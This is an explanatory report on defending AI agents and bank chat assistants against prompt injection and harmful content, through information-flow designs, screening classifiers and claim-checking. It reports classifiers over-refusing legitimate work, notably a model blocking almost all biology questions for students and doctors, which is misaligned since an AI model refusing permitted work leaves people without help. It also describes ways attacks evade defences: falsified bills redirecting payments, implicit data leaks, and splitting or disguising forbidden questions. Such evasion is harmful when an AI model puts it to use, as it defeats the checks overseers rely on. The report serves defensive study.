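*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent design built around two labels on data. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything computed from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol. Whatever the model writes inherits the labels of everything in its context, because the software cannot determine which parts influenced the output.

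Software can then enforce two policies. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the request for it and the values it uses are trusted. Data may be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Applied simply, these rules would soon leave an agent unable to act, because a single untrusted email would make everything it did afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results under names such as "email 1" and shows the planning model only the name. The planner can pass the email to another tool without reading it. It can also choose each step based on the results it is allowed to see, whereas CaMeL's planner writes its whole program at the start.

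Sometimes the planner needs some information about the hidden text. If a user asks the agent to check her mail for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar, the planner can have a reading model check for a request and accept only "yes" or "no" as the result. An attacker can falsify that answer, but it is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the details in a fixed format, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner.

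Labels can also differ within a single record. In one test, a user asked the agent to change her password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see amounts and dates, but not the untrusted descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password. This broke no policy, because the untrusted descriptions had not influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues had expected the policies to block this task, because a proper check would have included reading the descriptions.

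### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these papers use the test bed from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. It pairs each task with attacks suited to its setting, such as an instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker, for a total of 629 security cases. Fixed code checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the user, the attacker or both got what they wanted. *AgentDojo* does not use a model as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent could also hijack the judge.

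Its attacks are mostly generic, and the paper warns that defences need to be tested with attacks tailored to them. The lack of tailored attacks matters less for CaMeL's planner, which never reads the attack, than for a model trained to resist hostile wording. *Bounded Agents* (2026) takes the model's gullibility out of the test by inserting the attacker's tool call into the agent's run as if the model had already obeyed. This directly tests the principle behind all these designs, that a successful injection should do little harm.

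The table shows AgentDojo results for agents with and without the designs. Task completion was measured in runs without attacks. Randori, by Garby and colleagues, is a successor to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with its own design.

| Design | Tested by | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | Same test | 42% | 0 |
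| FIDES without policies | Same test | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | Same test | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 30% | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL with policies | Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | Not tested |
| CaMeL without policies, banking only | Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies, banking only | Same test | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, banking only | Same test | 75% | 2 of 432 |

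The percentages from Costa and colleagues are averages across the four settings. Their attack counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored incorrectly. For example, AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when the agent books the right hotel but quotes a review in which the attacker recommends another one.

With policies on, no attack succeeded against the ordinary agent, FIDES or CaMeL in these tests, but each completed fewer tasks than with policies off. Two attacks succeeded against Randori, which always enforces its policies. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. An unprotected agent completes 84% of tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the restricted basic agent grew to 16 points.

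*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness under CaMeL "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. The reruns in the table are less favourable, although their models and set-ups differ too much for an exact estimate. Part of the loss comes from poor planning. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed under both CaMeL and their extension of it because the program did not do what the user wanted, and a better planner should recover some of those. But CaMeL failed another 26 tasks, mostly because its policies blocked them. Garby and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 each completed 18 of 48 banking runs with policies on and at least 32 with them off. This suggests that the policies set the limit, so a better planner would help little with the tasks they forbid.

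### Where the guarantee stops

Separating the two models protects the choice of actions, and labels restrict where data can go, but neither ensures that the data is true. A hostile email can still cause the agent to send an empty or misleading summary to the right person. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks using false data succeeded in 23.1% of attempts against CaMeL with ordinary policies and in none with stricter ones. However, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

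Paying a bill from a file shows why this gap is hard to close. The account number has to come from the file, so a policy that allows the payment also lets an attacker who replaces the file direct the payment to their own account. Both of Randori's failures were of this kind. The genuine bill and the false one carry the same label, so telling them apart requires judging their contents. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has the same problem and regard such cases as the limit of defences based on information flow.

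The guarantee also assumes that the software tracks labels correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. They also found that secrets can leak through code that doesn't run. For example, a program might set a public variable to "rich" and change it to "not rich" if the account balance is below some threshold. When the balance is high, the change doesn't happen, so the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though the value "rich" reveals that the balance is at or above the threshold. The program can then email that value to anyone.

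A planner can itself undo the separation between the plan and untrusted data. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tools ran. An attack succeeded this way with CaMeL's security policies turned off.

Other gaps come from what the designers chose to trust. CaMeL trusts the user's request, which makes sense for an employee's own assistant, but the bank's customer may be the attacker. If he claims a manager has approved three refunds, the planner treats the claim as part of a legitimate request, so the bank needs fixed limits on refunds to stop him. FIDES normally treats the agent's final answer as harmless, but in EchoLeak data leaked through an image in the answer. Costa and colleagues say builders can also apply the policies to answers, and anyone whose software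 loads images or links should do so.

Someone also has to write and maintain these policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that each tool has its own policy function, so a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Adopting only part of the design may not help much. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a filter that applied CaMeL's principle only to computer commands, and the filter hardly changed the rate of successful attacks, though the paper limits this finding to its own adaptation of CaMeL.

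### Newer designs and products

Several designs from 2026 try to recover the lost tasks without dropping the policies. Randori's planner can approve a particular use of untrusted data, such as paying the account named in a bill. It gives this approval before reading anything untrusted, so an injection cannot influence the decision. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with this ability and 30 without it. Only two of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded on this test, but the approvals made both possible. A planner could also approve too much, and the proofs that Garby and colleagues give for their system do not rule this out.

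Another approach is to tell the planner about the rules, so that it avoids plans the software will refuse. *CaMeLoT* describes an extension that checks the whole program before the first tool call and explains any violation to the planner, which can then repair the program. The extension can also enforce rules that a check on a single call cannot, such as "whoever opens an incident ticket must later resolve it or escalate it". It reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo; the other six needed information available only at run time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that a planner that takes the policies into account completes more tasks and needs less human oversight than earlier designs that enforced the same policies but did not consider them when planning.

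Some designs keep the ordinary agent, in which one model both reads and plans. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has such an agent write code in a language whose type system rejects forbidden data flows. This blocked every AgentDojo attack except one of the misjudged hotel cases, and the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. *Environment Steering* (2026) controls data flows outside the model and reports that average task success on AgentDojo rose by 12.7% while attack success fell by 23.7%. But its policies were too restrictive for one strong model, Kimi K2.5, and disallowed some safe actions. *SecureClaw*'s own design, which also keeps the ordinary agent, completed 59 of the 97 tasks against CaMeL's 29, but a small share of attacks succeeded.

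A bank might reasonably accept that trade-off for an assistant that answers questions about fees but not for one that moves money between accounts. The loss of usefulness may also be smaller for narrow work than AgentDojo's results suggest, because AgentDojo includes many tasks that require an agent to act on text written by strangers, whereas a fee assistant can usually take a refund amount from the bank's own records.

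Few companies seem to use such designs so far. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. At the time, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) stated that most agents in production relied on a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions. The release gives developers labels to use but doesn't show how many use them.

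Google has built a looser version of this design into Chrome. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action that the browsing agent proposes. Google says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a description of the action and can veto it, and the browser limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, so hostile text can influence its plans. The critic makes it harder for a bad plan to take effect, but it is a language model and can misjudge an action, so it cannot provide the guarantee that CaMeL gets from a planner that never receives the page's content.

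## How is free text screened on its way in and out?

CaMeL and similar designs limit the actions that hostile text can trigger, but they don't check what a message or an answer contains. A customer can still paste her card number into the chat, ask how to forge a cheque or receive an insulting reply. Organisations deal with these cases by screening the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out.

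### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a customer writes to the bank's assistant: "This $35 fee is killing me. Refund it to my card, 4111 1111 1111 1111."

Pattern rules run first because they are fast and need little computing power. One rule searches for 16-digit numbers that could be card numbers. Card numbers contain a check digit, which lets the code rule out most other 16-digit numbers, such as order numbers. Working from the right, the code doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all 16 values. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of 10, though about one random 16-digit number in ten also passes. The software replaces the card number with a label such as CARD-1 and keeps the original in a table outside the model. Payment software can still look it up, but the number never reaches the model or its vendor.

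Names and addresses have no check digit, so software has to find them with a trained model, which misses some. In the output, whether a personal detail is a leak depends on who receives it. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 has a category for "sensitive, nonpublic personal information", according to the model card that NVIDIA hosts, but a customer's own balance fits that description too, and she is allowed to see it. A bank can check more dependably with code that compares every account number in an answer with the logged-in customer's accounts.

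Next, an input classifier estimates how likely the message is to fall into a forbidden category, such as threats or self-harm. It has to give "killing me" a low score because the phrase is a complaint about a fee. A separate classifier checks for injected instructions. If every score is below its threshold, the message goes to the model, and an output classifier then checks the answer.

The bank can hold the answer back until the classifier has read all of it. This gives the classifier the most evidence but makes the customer wait, which is acceptable for a two-sentence answer about a fee. Alternatively, the classifier can score the text as it appears and stop it midway, but by then the customer may already have read something she shouldn't have. A coding assistant that writes for several minutes needs this second method. Stopping text midway also needs careful engineering. *Constitutional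 Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests of Anthropic's classifiers, an attacker's apparent breakthrough was due to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Input and output screens have different effects, so using both adds more than redundancy. An input screen stops a harmful request before the model processes it, but it also stops requests that the model would have handled well by itself. An output screen gives the model a chance to respond safely to an unsafe message. In some of Meta's internal tests of Llama Guard 4, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did but also caused more refusals.

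When a screen flags something, the software can block it and show a fixed message, ask the model to rewrite the answer and screen it again, or pass the conversation to staff. The right choice depends on the category of content. The software can refuse a request for help with forgery with a fixed message, but it should not send one to a customer who writes that her debts have made her want to die.

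### How a screening classifier is built

Screening begins with a written policy that states what is forbidden and what is allowed in each category. The policy in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) has six categories, including violence, criminal planning and self-harm. Its self-harm rule rejects even a supportive reply to a person who expresses suicidal intent if the reply doesn't link to health resources.

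The developers then need examples. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from a public collection of hostile conversations and had a Llama model write a response to each. Meta's in-house testers labelled the resulting 13,997 pairs. The developers used three quarters of them to train a small language model to write "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the category. Each word is a single token, so the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first token serves as the score.

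Labelling by hand is slow, and a new policy requires new labels. Sharma and colleagues instead gave a language model without safety training a list of permitted and restricted topics, which they call a constitution, and had it write requests along with harmful and harmless answers. They then multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. When the policy changes, the developers can generate a new training set. *HaloGuard 1.0-4B* describes an open classifier whose developer used a similar method to expand 46 policies into about 1.26 million training records.

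HaloGuard's developer also pairs harmful examples with similar harmless ones. For a bank, a pair might be "How do I clone a card?" and "How do I report a cloned card?" Without such pairs, a classifier may learn to flag every mention of cloned cards, including those from victims.

Finally, somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the probability of harm above which the filter blocks a message. Let c be the loss from blocking a harmless message and m the loss from letting a harmful one through. If a message is harmful with probability p, blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)c, and letting it through has an expected loss of pm. Blocking therefore has the lower expected loss when p is greater than c/(c + m). If letting a harmful message through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1%.

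These costs are hard to estimate, so Sharma and colleagues limited wrongful flags and looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, they allowed the rate of wrongful flags to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. Deployers also need to check the scores against their own traffic. About half the messages in Llama Guard's training data were safe, whereas almost all messages from a bank's customers are, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a customer's message has an even chance of being harmful.

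### Fixed categories, written policies and scripts

Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, such as defamation, privacy and specialised financial advice. A developer can drop a category, and Inan and colleagues had some success adding new ones to the original model's instructions, but the classifier works best with the policy it was trained on. Some categories suit a bank badly, since its assistant may well be supposed to give specialised financial advice. A standard list also doesn't cover promising a refund that the bank never agreed to. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the original Llama Guard cannot guarantee reliable results, because they depend on how well the underlying model understands the categories.

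Llama Guard 4 misses considerably more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. On Meta's test set, it caught 69% of unsafe English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages, including French, Hindi and Thai, it caught an average of only 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. Since it flagged fewer answers of both kinds, a lower threshold for those languages might catch more unsafe answers, but it would also wrongly flag more safe ones. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that the model is optimised for English text. A bank with many Spanish-speaking customers should therefore test its screens in Spanish rather than rely on the English results.

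OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced models that read the deploying organisation's own policy each time they classify a text. The bank can write "Do not promise a refund before the payment system has confirmed it" and change the wording the next day without retraining the model. Staff can read the model's reasoning about the policy, which it produces before it gives a label, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy.

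In OpenAI's internal test, the larger of the two models got 46.3% of cases right, slightly more than the much bigger GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, which got 43.2%. These scores are low partly because a case counted as right only if the model's labels were correct under every policy it was given. For example, a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time if its errors were independent. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. The evidence on performance across languages is indirect. The larger model scored 84.4% in French and 60.2% in Yoruba on exam questions in a chat setting, but OpenAI did not test how well it applies a policy in either language.

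Reasoning also takes time and computing power. OpenAI's own version of the system runs only on content that smaller, faster classifiers have selected. Sometimes it runs after the user has received the answer, when it can only prevent further harm. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI has spent up to 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning in some launches.

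Scripted dialogue rules specify how a conversation should go. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presents an NVIDIA toolkit that includes Colang, a small language for writing such scripts. When a message arrives, a language model first reduces it to a short standard description, such as "ask for investment advice", using similar examples that the developer supplied. If a script exists for that description, the software follows it, and the next step may be to decline and offer an appointment with an adviser. Otherwise, the language model decides what to do next. The model then writes the reply.

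A bank can read such a script and know what should happen, which is harder with a classifier's score. But a script takes effect only if the model describes the message correctly, and it covers only the conversations that somebody anticipated. Rebedea and colleagues tested the method on 231 banking messages with 77 purposes and found that it needed at least three examples of each purpose to work well. The toolkit can also run moderation screens before and after the model. With both screens, GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 2% of helpful ones. Without them, it blocked 93% of harmful requests. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety. Each step can require another call to a language model, and *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) criticised the toolkit for having no control over the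 resulting cost.

### How many flags are right?

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when very few messages are harmful. Suppose the bank receives 1,000,000 messages a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, break its policy. A screen catches 95% of these, or 950. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990. Only 8.7% of the 10,940 flagged messages break the policy. If an employee needs a minute to review each one, the reviews take about 182 hours of work a day.

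In general, if π is the share of messages that are harmful, r the share of harmful messages that the screen catches and f the share of harmless messages that it flags, the proportion of flags that are right is πr/(πr + (1 − π)f). This proportion can't be worked out from an accuracy figure alone. At the bank's base rate of 0.1%, a screen that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Anthropic reported "96% accuracy in preliminary testing" for a classifier of nuclear-related conversations that it built with US government laboratories. If a classifier were wrong about 4% of harmful messages and 4% of harmless ones, only 2.3% of its flags would be right at the bank's base rate.

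A second screen can help a great deal. Suppose it also catches 95% of harmful messages but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first screen's. The result depends on how the bank combines the two screens.

| Rule for flagging | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
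| Both screens must agree | about 903 | about 200 | 82% |
| Either screen is enough | about 998 | about 29,770 | 3.2% |

Requiring agreement removes nearly all the false alarms but almost doubles the number of harmful messages that get through, from 50 to about 97. That trade-off may be acceptable for rude language but not for death threats.

The 82% also assumes that the two screens make mistakes independently, but two screens often make the same ones. Screens trained on similar examples may both flag a complaint about a fee because it contains the word "killing". If the second screen repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 15% of the remaining flags would be right. The bank can measure this overlap by running both screens on the same sample of harmless messages and counting how often both flag the same message.

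*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from attempted jailbreaks. Two classifiers built from separate language models gave more similar scores than independent classifiers would, and combining them helped only modestly. A classifier that used the protected model's internal calculations gave scores less similar to those of a separate classifier, and those two worked much better together. A bank that buys a second screen should therefore look for one that works differently from the first.

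### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer most questions on a forbidden subject in detail. Developers worry more about these than about a single forbidden answer because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

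Sharma and colleagues first tested classifiers on the input and output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 active participants spent a total of more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for use in a product.

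Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on an expanded list of harmless topics. Against a set of machine-generated jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The 86% is too high for a typical attempt, because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed against a model without safety training. The improved classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and, as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) points out, was not statistically significant. The same post reports a week-long public challenge in which one participant found a universal jailbreak.

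Later testing exposed a weakness in screening inputs and outputs separately. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across a long piece of code, or have the model call a dangerous chemical a food flavouring. The output classifier then received what seemed to be a harmless recipe. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which assesses the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This took 50% more compute to run, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier in front to decide which exchanges needed the full check.

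The final version uses a linear probe for the first check. While a language model writes, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over several tokens so that one alarming word wouldn't trigger it. If the score is high, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the software combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. A bank that reaches a model only through a vendor's interface cannot add such a probe itself, because it has no access to the activations.

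Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious jailbreak if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
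| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at about 1% of the cost of running the model. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because serious jailbreaks were so rare. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce between three and four serious jailbreaks, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No tester in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. However, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, so hours of human effort are no longer a sufficient measure of a system's strength.

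Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but that compares it with the 0.38% from 2025, which came from a different test. The 0.05% also includes justified refusals. In the table, refusals fell by about a third from the oldest system to the newest, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the newest. Out of every million messages, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would have refused about 500. If only ten of the million had really sought help with a weapon, at least 98% of those refusals would have been wrongful, yet hardly any customers would have noticed.

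### Legitimate requests refused

Customers notice when a screen covers a whole subject. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could substantially help a weapon-maker. This follows from the threshold formula, under which even a tiny probability of harm justifies a block when a miss could be catastrophic. The block mostly affected students, patients and doctors. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators also couldn't fully test the model, because its classifiers refused some of their prompts or sent them to an older model.

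*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic had rewritten the constitution with advice from outside experts, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for how many more the classifier misses. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked for general users because the same question could come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Anthropic is developing separate access for verified researchers, because a person's identity can provide evidence of their purpose when the wording of a question does not.

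An older model can answer a flagged question that would otherwise be refused, as happened in the injection tests on Fable 5.1. Users of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 receive a notice when the model changes, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. This fallback helps a student whose homework question is flagged, but the older model may be easier to hijack.

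The switch is off by default for businesses that build on these models. Unless a bank's developers configure it, a blocked request returns only a signal that the model has stopped, so they need to prepare a reply for the assistant to give in that case. The checks also cover files, search results and everything else the model reads, so a stranger who puts alarming words in a payment reference might be able to stop the assistant from answering a customer.

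### Harm spread over many messages

A screen that checks one message at a time misses harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a user asks a bank's assistant how to add a payee, what the daily transfer limit is, how to raise it, and how soon a transfer becomes final. Each question is routine, but together they might come from a thief with a stolen password or from someone buying a house. Participants in the test by Sharma and colleagues used similar methods, including escalating slowly over several turns and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts.

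An exchange classifier helps because it reads the earlier turns, but it cannot connect questions a person asks in separate sessions or from different accounts. The organisation has to keep records and look for patterns in them to make those connections. More screening also means more false alarms. If a screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, a harmless ten-message conversation has a 9.6% chance of at least one flag.

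Keeping records conflicts with privacy, which is a particular concern for banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a way to detect misuse while the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that every US bank classed as globally systemically important gave feedback on the design, and that Anthropic's employees do not review the conversations. If so, the bank's own staff have to investigate flagged activity, and they are better placed to tell a house purchase from a theft.

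### Restricting the form of the answer

Sometimes an organisation can avoid free text. When the bank's assistant requests a refund, the payment software takes a tool call with fixed fields, such as an account number and an amount. Constrained decoding guarantees that format. The developer writes a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next. Before drawing each token, the decoding software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the others to add up to one.

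Suppose the model has written the label for the amount field and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "35", 0.3 to "the" and 0.1 to "350" as the next token. The grammar permits only digits there, so the software removes "the", which raises the probability of "35" to about 0.86 and that of "350" to about 0.14. The payment software will always receive a number, but if the correct amount is 35, that number will be ten times too high one time in seven.

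A grammar can further restrict a currency field to three codes, or a classifier's verdict to "safe" and "unsafe", so that other software can rely on getting one of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models support this under the name Structured Outputs. But if a field accepts only "yes" or "no", a model that lacks the information must still choose one, so designers should include "unknown" as an option. And if the format has a field for an explanation to the customer, the model can write any text there, including a fee that doesn't exist.

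## How is a free-form answer checked for truth?

In November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's answer, people who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow retroactive applications. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

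Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected this argument. He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers should not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT was released, so the false rule may not have come from a language model. But the tribunal's reasoning about responsibility applies to any chatbot.

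According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's new framework for US bank examiners also treats inaccurate AI statements to customers as a compliance matter, including invented information about "fees, rates, account status, or policies". It suggests that banks limit what their systems may state automatically, verify higher-stakes answers, and correct errors promptly. The framework creates no new enforceable requirements, but a false statement about a fee may already break rules against deceptive practices.

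### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Unlike a credit score, an answer about fees can't be checked against a later outcome, and it can contain ten claims, some true and some false. Confident wording doesn't show that an answer is true, because a language model generates words based on how probable they are in the context. For example, "The fee is $35" and "The fee is $25" are equally fluent.

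A longer answer is also more likely to contain at least one error. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured errors both per claim and per answer. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for answering with retrieval.) They examined eight systems' answers to 149 English questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. When GPT-5 used keyword search, an average of only 1.5% of the claims in its GDPR answers were unsupported or contradicted. But the answers averaged 17.9 claims, and 20.1% of the answers contained at least one such claim. If errors were independent, the share would be about 24%, but it was slightly lower because errors tended to cluster in the same answers.

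GPT-4 with a different search method also had failed claims in 20.1% of its answers. A larger share of its claims failed (3.0%), but its answers were shorter, averaging 6.9 claims. A vendor could truthfully advertise an error rate of either 1.5% or 20.1% for the GPT-5 system, so a buyer needs to know whether the figure counts claims or answers.

An unsupported claim may still be true, so Das and colleagues counted contradicted claims separately. These counts look unreliable. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, they report that 16.6% of answers contained a contradicted claim but only 8.3% contained a contradicted or unsupported claim. The first figure cannot be larger than the second if both counts used the same evidence.

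### Retrieval from approved sources

The most common control is to give the model reliable documents to answer from. The bank selects approved documents, such as its fee schedule and account terms, and makes someone responsible for keeping each one current. In the system prompt, it instructs the model to answer only from the passages retrieved from these documents and placed in the context.

Retrieval works well when the right passage reaches the model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, withheld the source passages in their tests because models that had them made too few errors to study. A deployed system has to find the passage first, and can fail. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval in agents, lists causes of errors that remain after retrieval. A passage may be on the right topic but lack the necessary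 fact, two documents may conflict, or the model may overlook something in the middle of a long context. An agent can also repeat an early mistake in its later searches and build on it.

The table shows the share of answers in the study by Das and colleagues that had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while search by meaning compares numerical representations of the question and each passage.

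| Model | GDPR, keyword search | GDPR, search by meaning | Civil code, keyword search | Civil code, search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 did better with keyword search on both sets of questions, and GPT-4 did better with search by meaning. A bank therefore has to test the combination it plans to use, because a good result for the model or the search method alone is weak evidence of how well the two will work together. Newer models may make fewer errors than these four.

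When a fact such as a fee is in a database, the bank can use ordinary code to look it up and insert it into a sentence that staff have approved, instead of having the model state it. This is one way to limit what the system may state automatically, which the OCC's framework suggests doing.

### Testing each claim against a source

Once the model has written an answer, software can check the text against the documents. It first splits the answer into claims, which are statements small enough to check individually. According to Das and colleagues, an early example of this method was FActScore, a 2023 measure, and a later tool called RefChecker writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as ("overdraft fee", "costs", "$35"). The software then looks for the most relevant passage and gives it to an entailment classifier along with the claim. A passage entails a claim if the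 claim must be true whenever the passage is true. The classifier labels the claim "entailed", "contradicted" or "neutral", where "neutral" means that the passage doesn't establish whether the claim is true or false.

Suppose the bank's assistant writes: "The overdraft fee is $35. We don't charge it if you are overdrawn by $50 or less. If your wages arrive within 24 hours, we cancel the fee."

| Claim | Passage found | Verdict | Is it true? |
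|---|---|---|---|
| The fee is $35 | Current fee schedule: "Overdraft fee: $35" | Entailed | Yes |
| There is no fee for an overdraft of $50 or less | 2024 leaflet: "No fee if you are overdrawn by $50 or less" | Entailed | No, the limit is now $5 |
| The bank cancels the fee if wages arrive within 24 hours | Account terms: "Wages are available on the day we receive them" | Neutral | No, the bank has no such rule |

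The check correctly rejects the third claim but approves the second, because the leaflet supports it. If the software deletes the third claim and sends the rest, every remaining statement has a source, but a customer who is overdrawn by $30 will still get an unexpected fee.

The classifier has made no mistake here, so a better one would not help. The bank has to give each document a start date and an end date and make the search software ignore expired documents. It can also have the classifier compare each claim with every relevant current passage and flag any contradiction, rather than stop at the first passage that supports the claim. Neither step helps if the current fee schedule contains an error.

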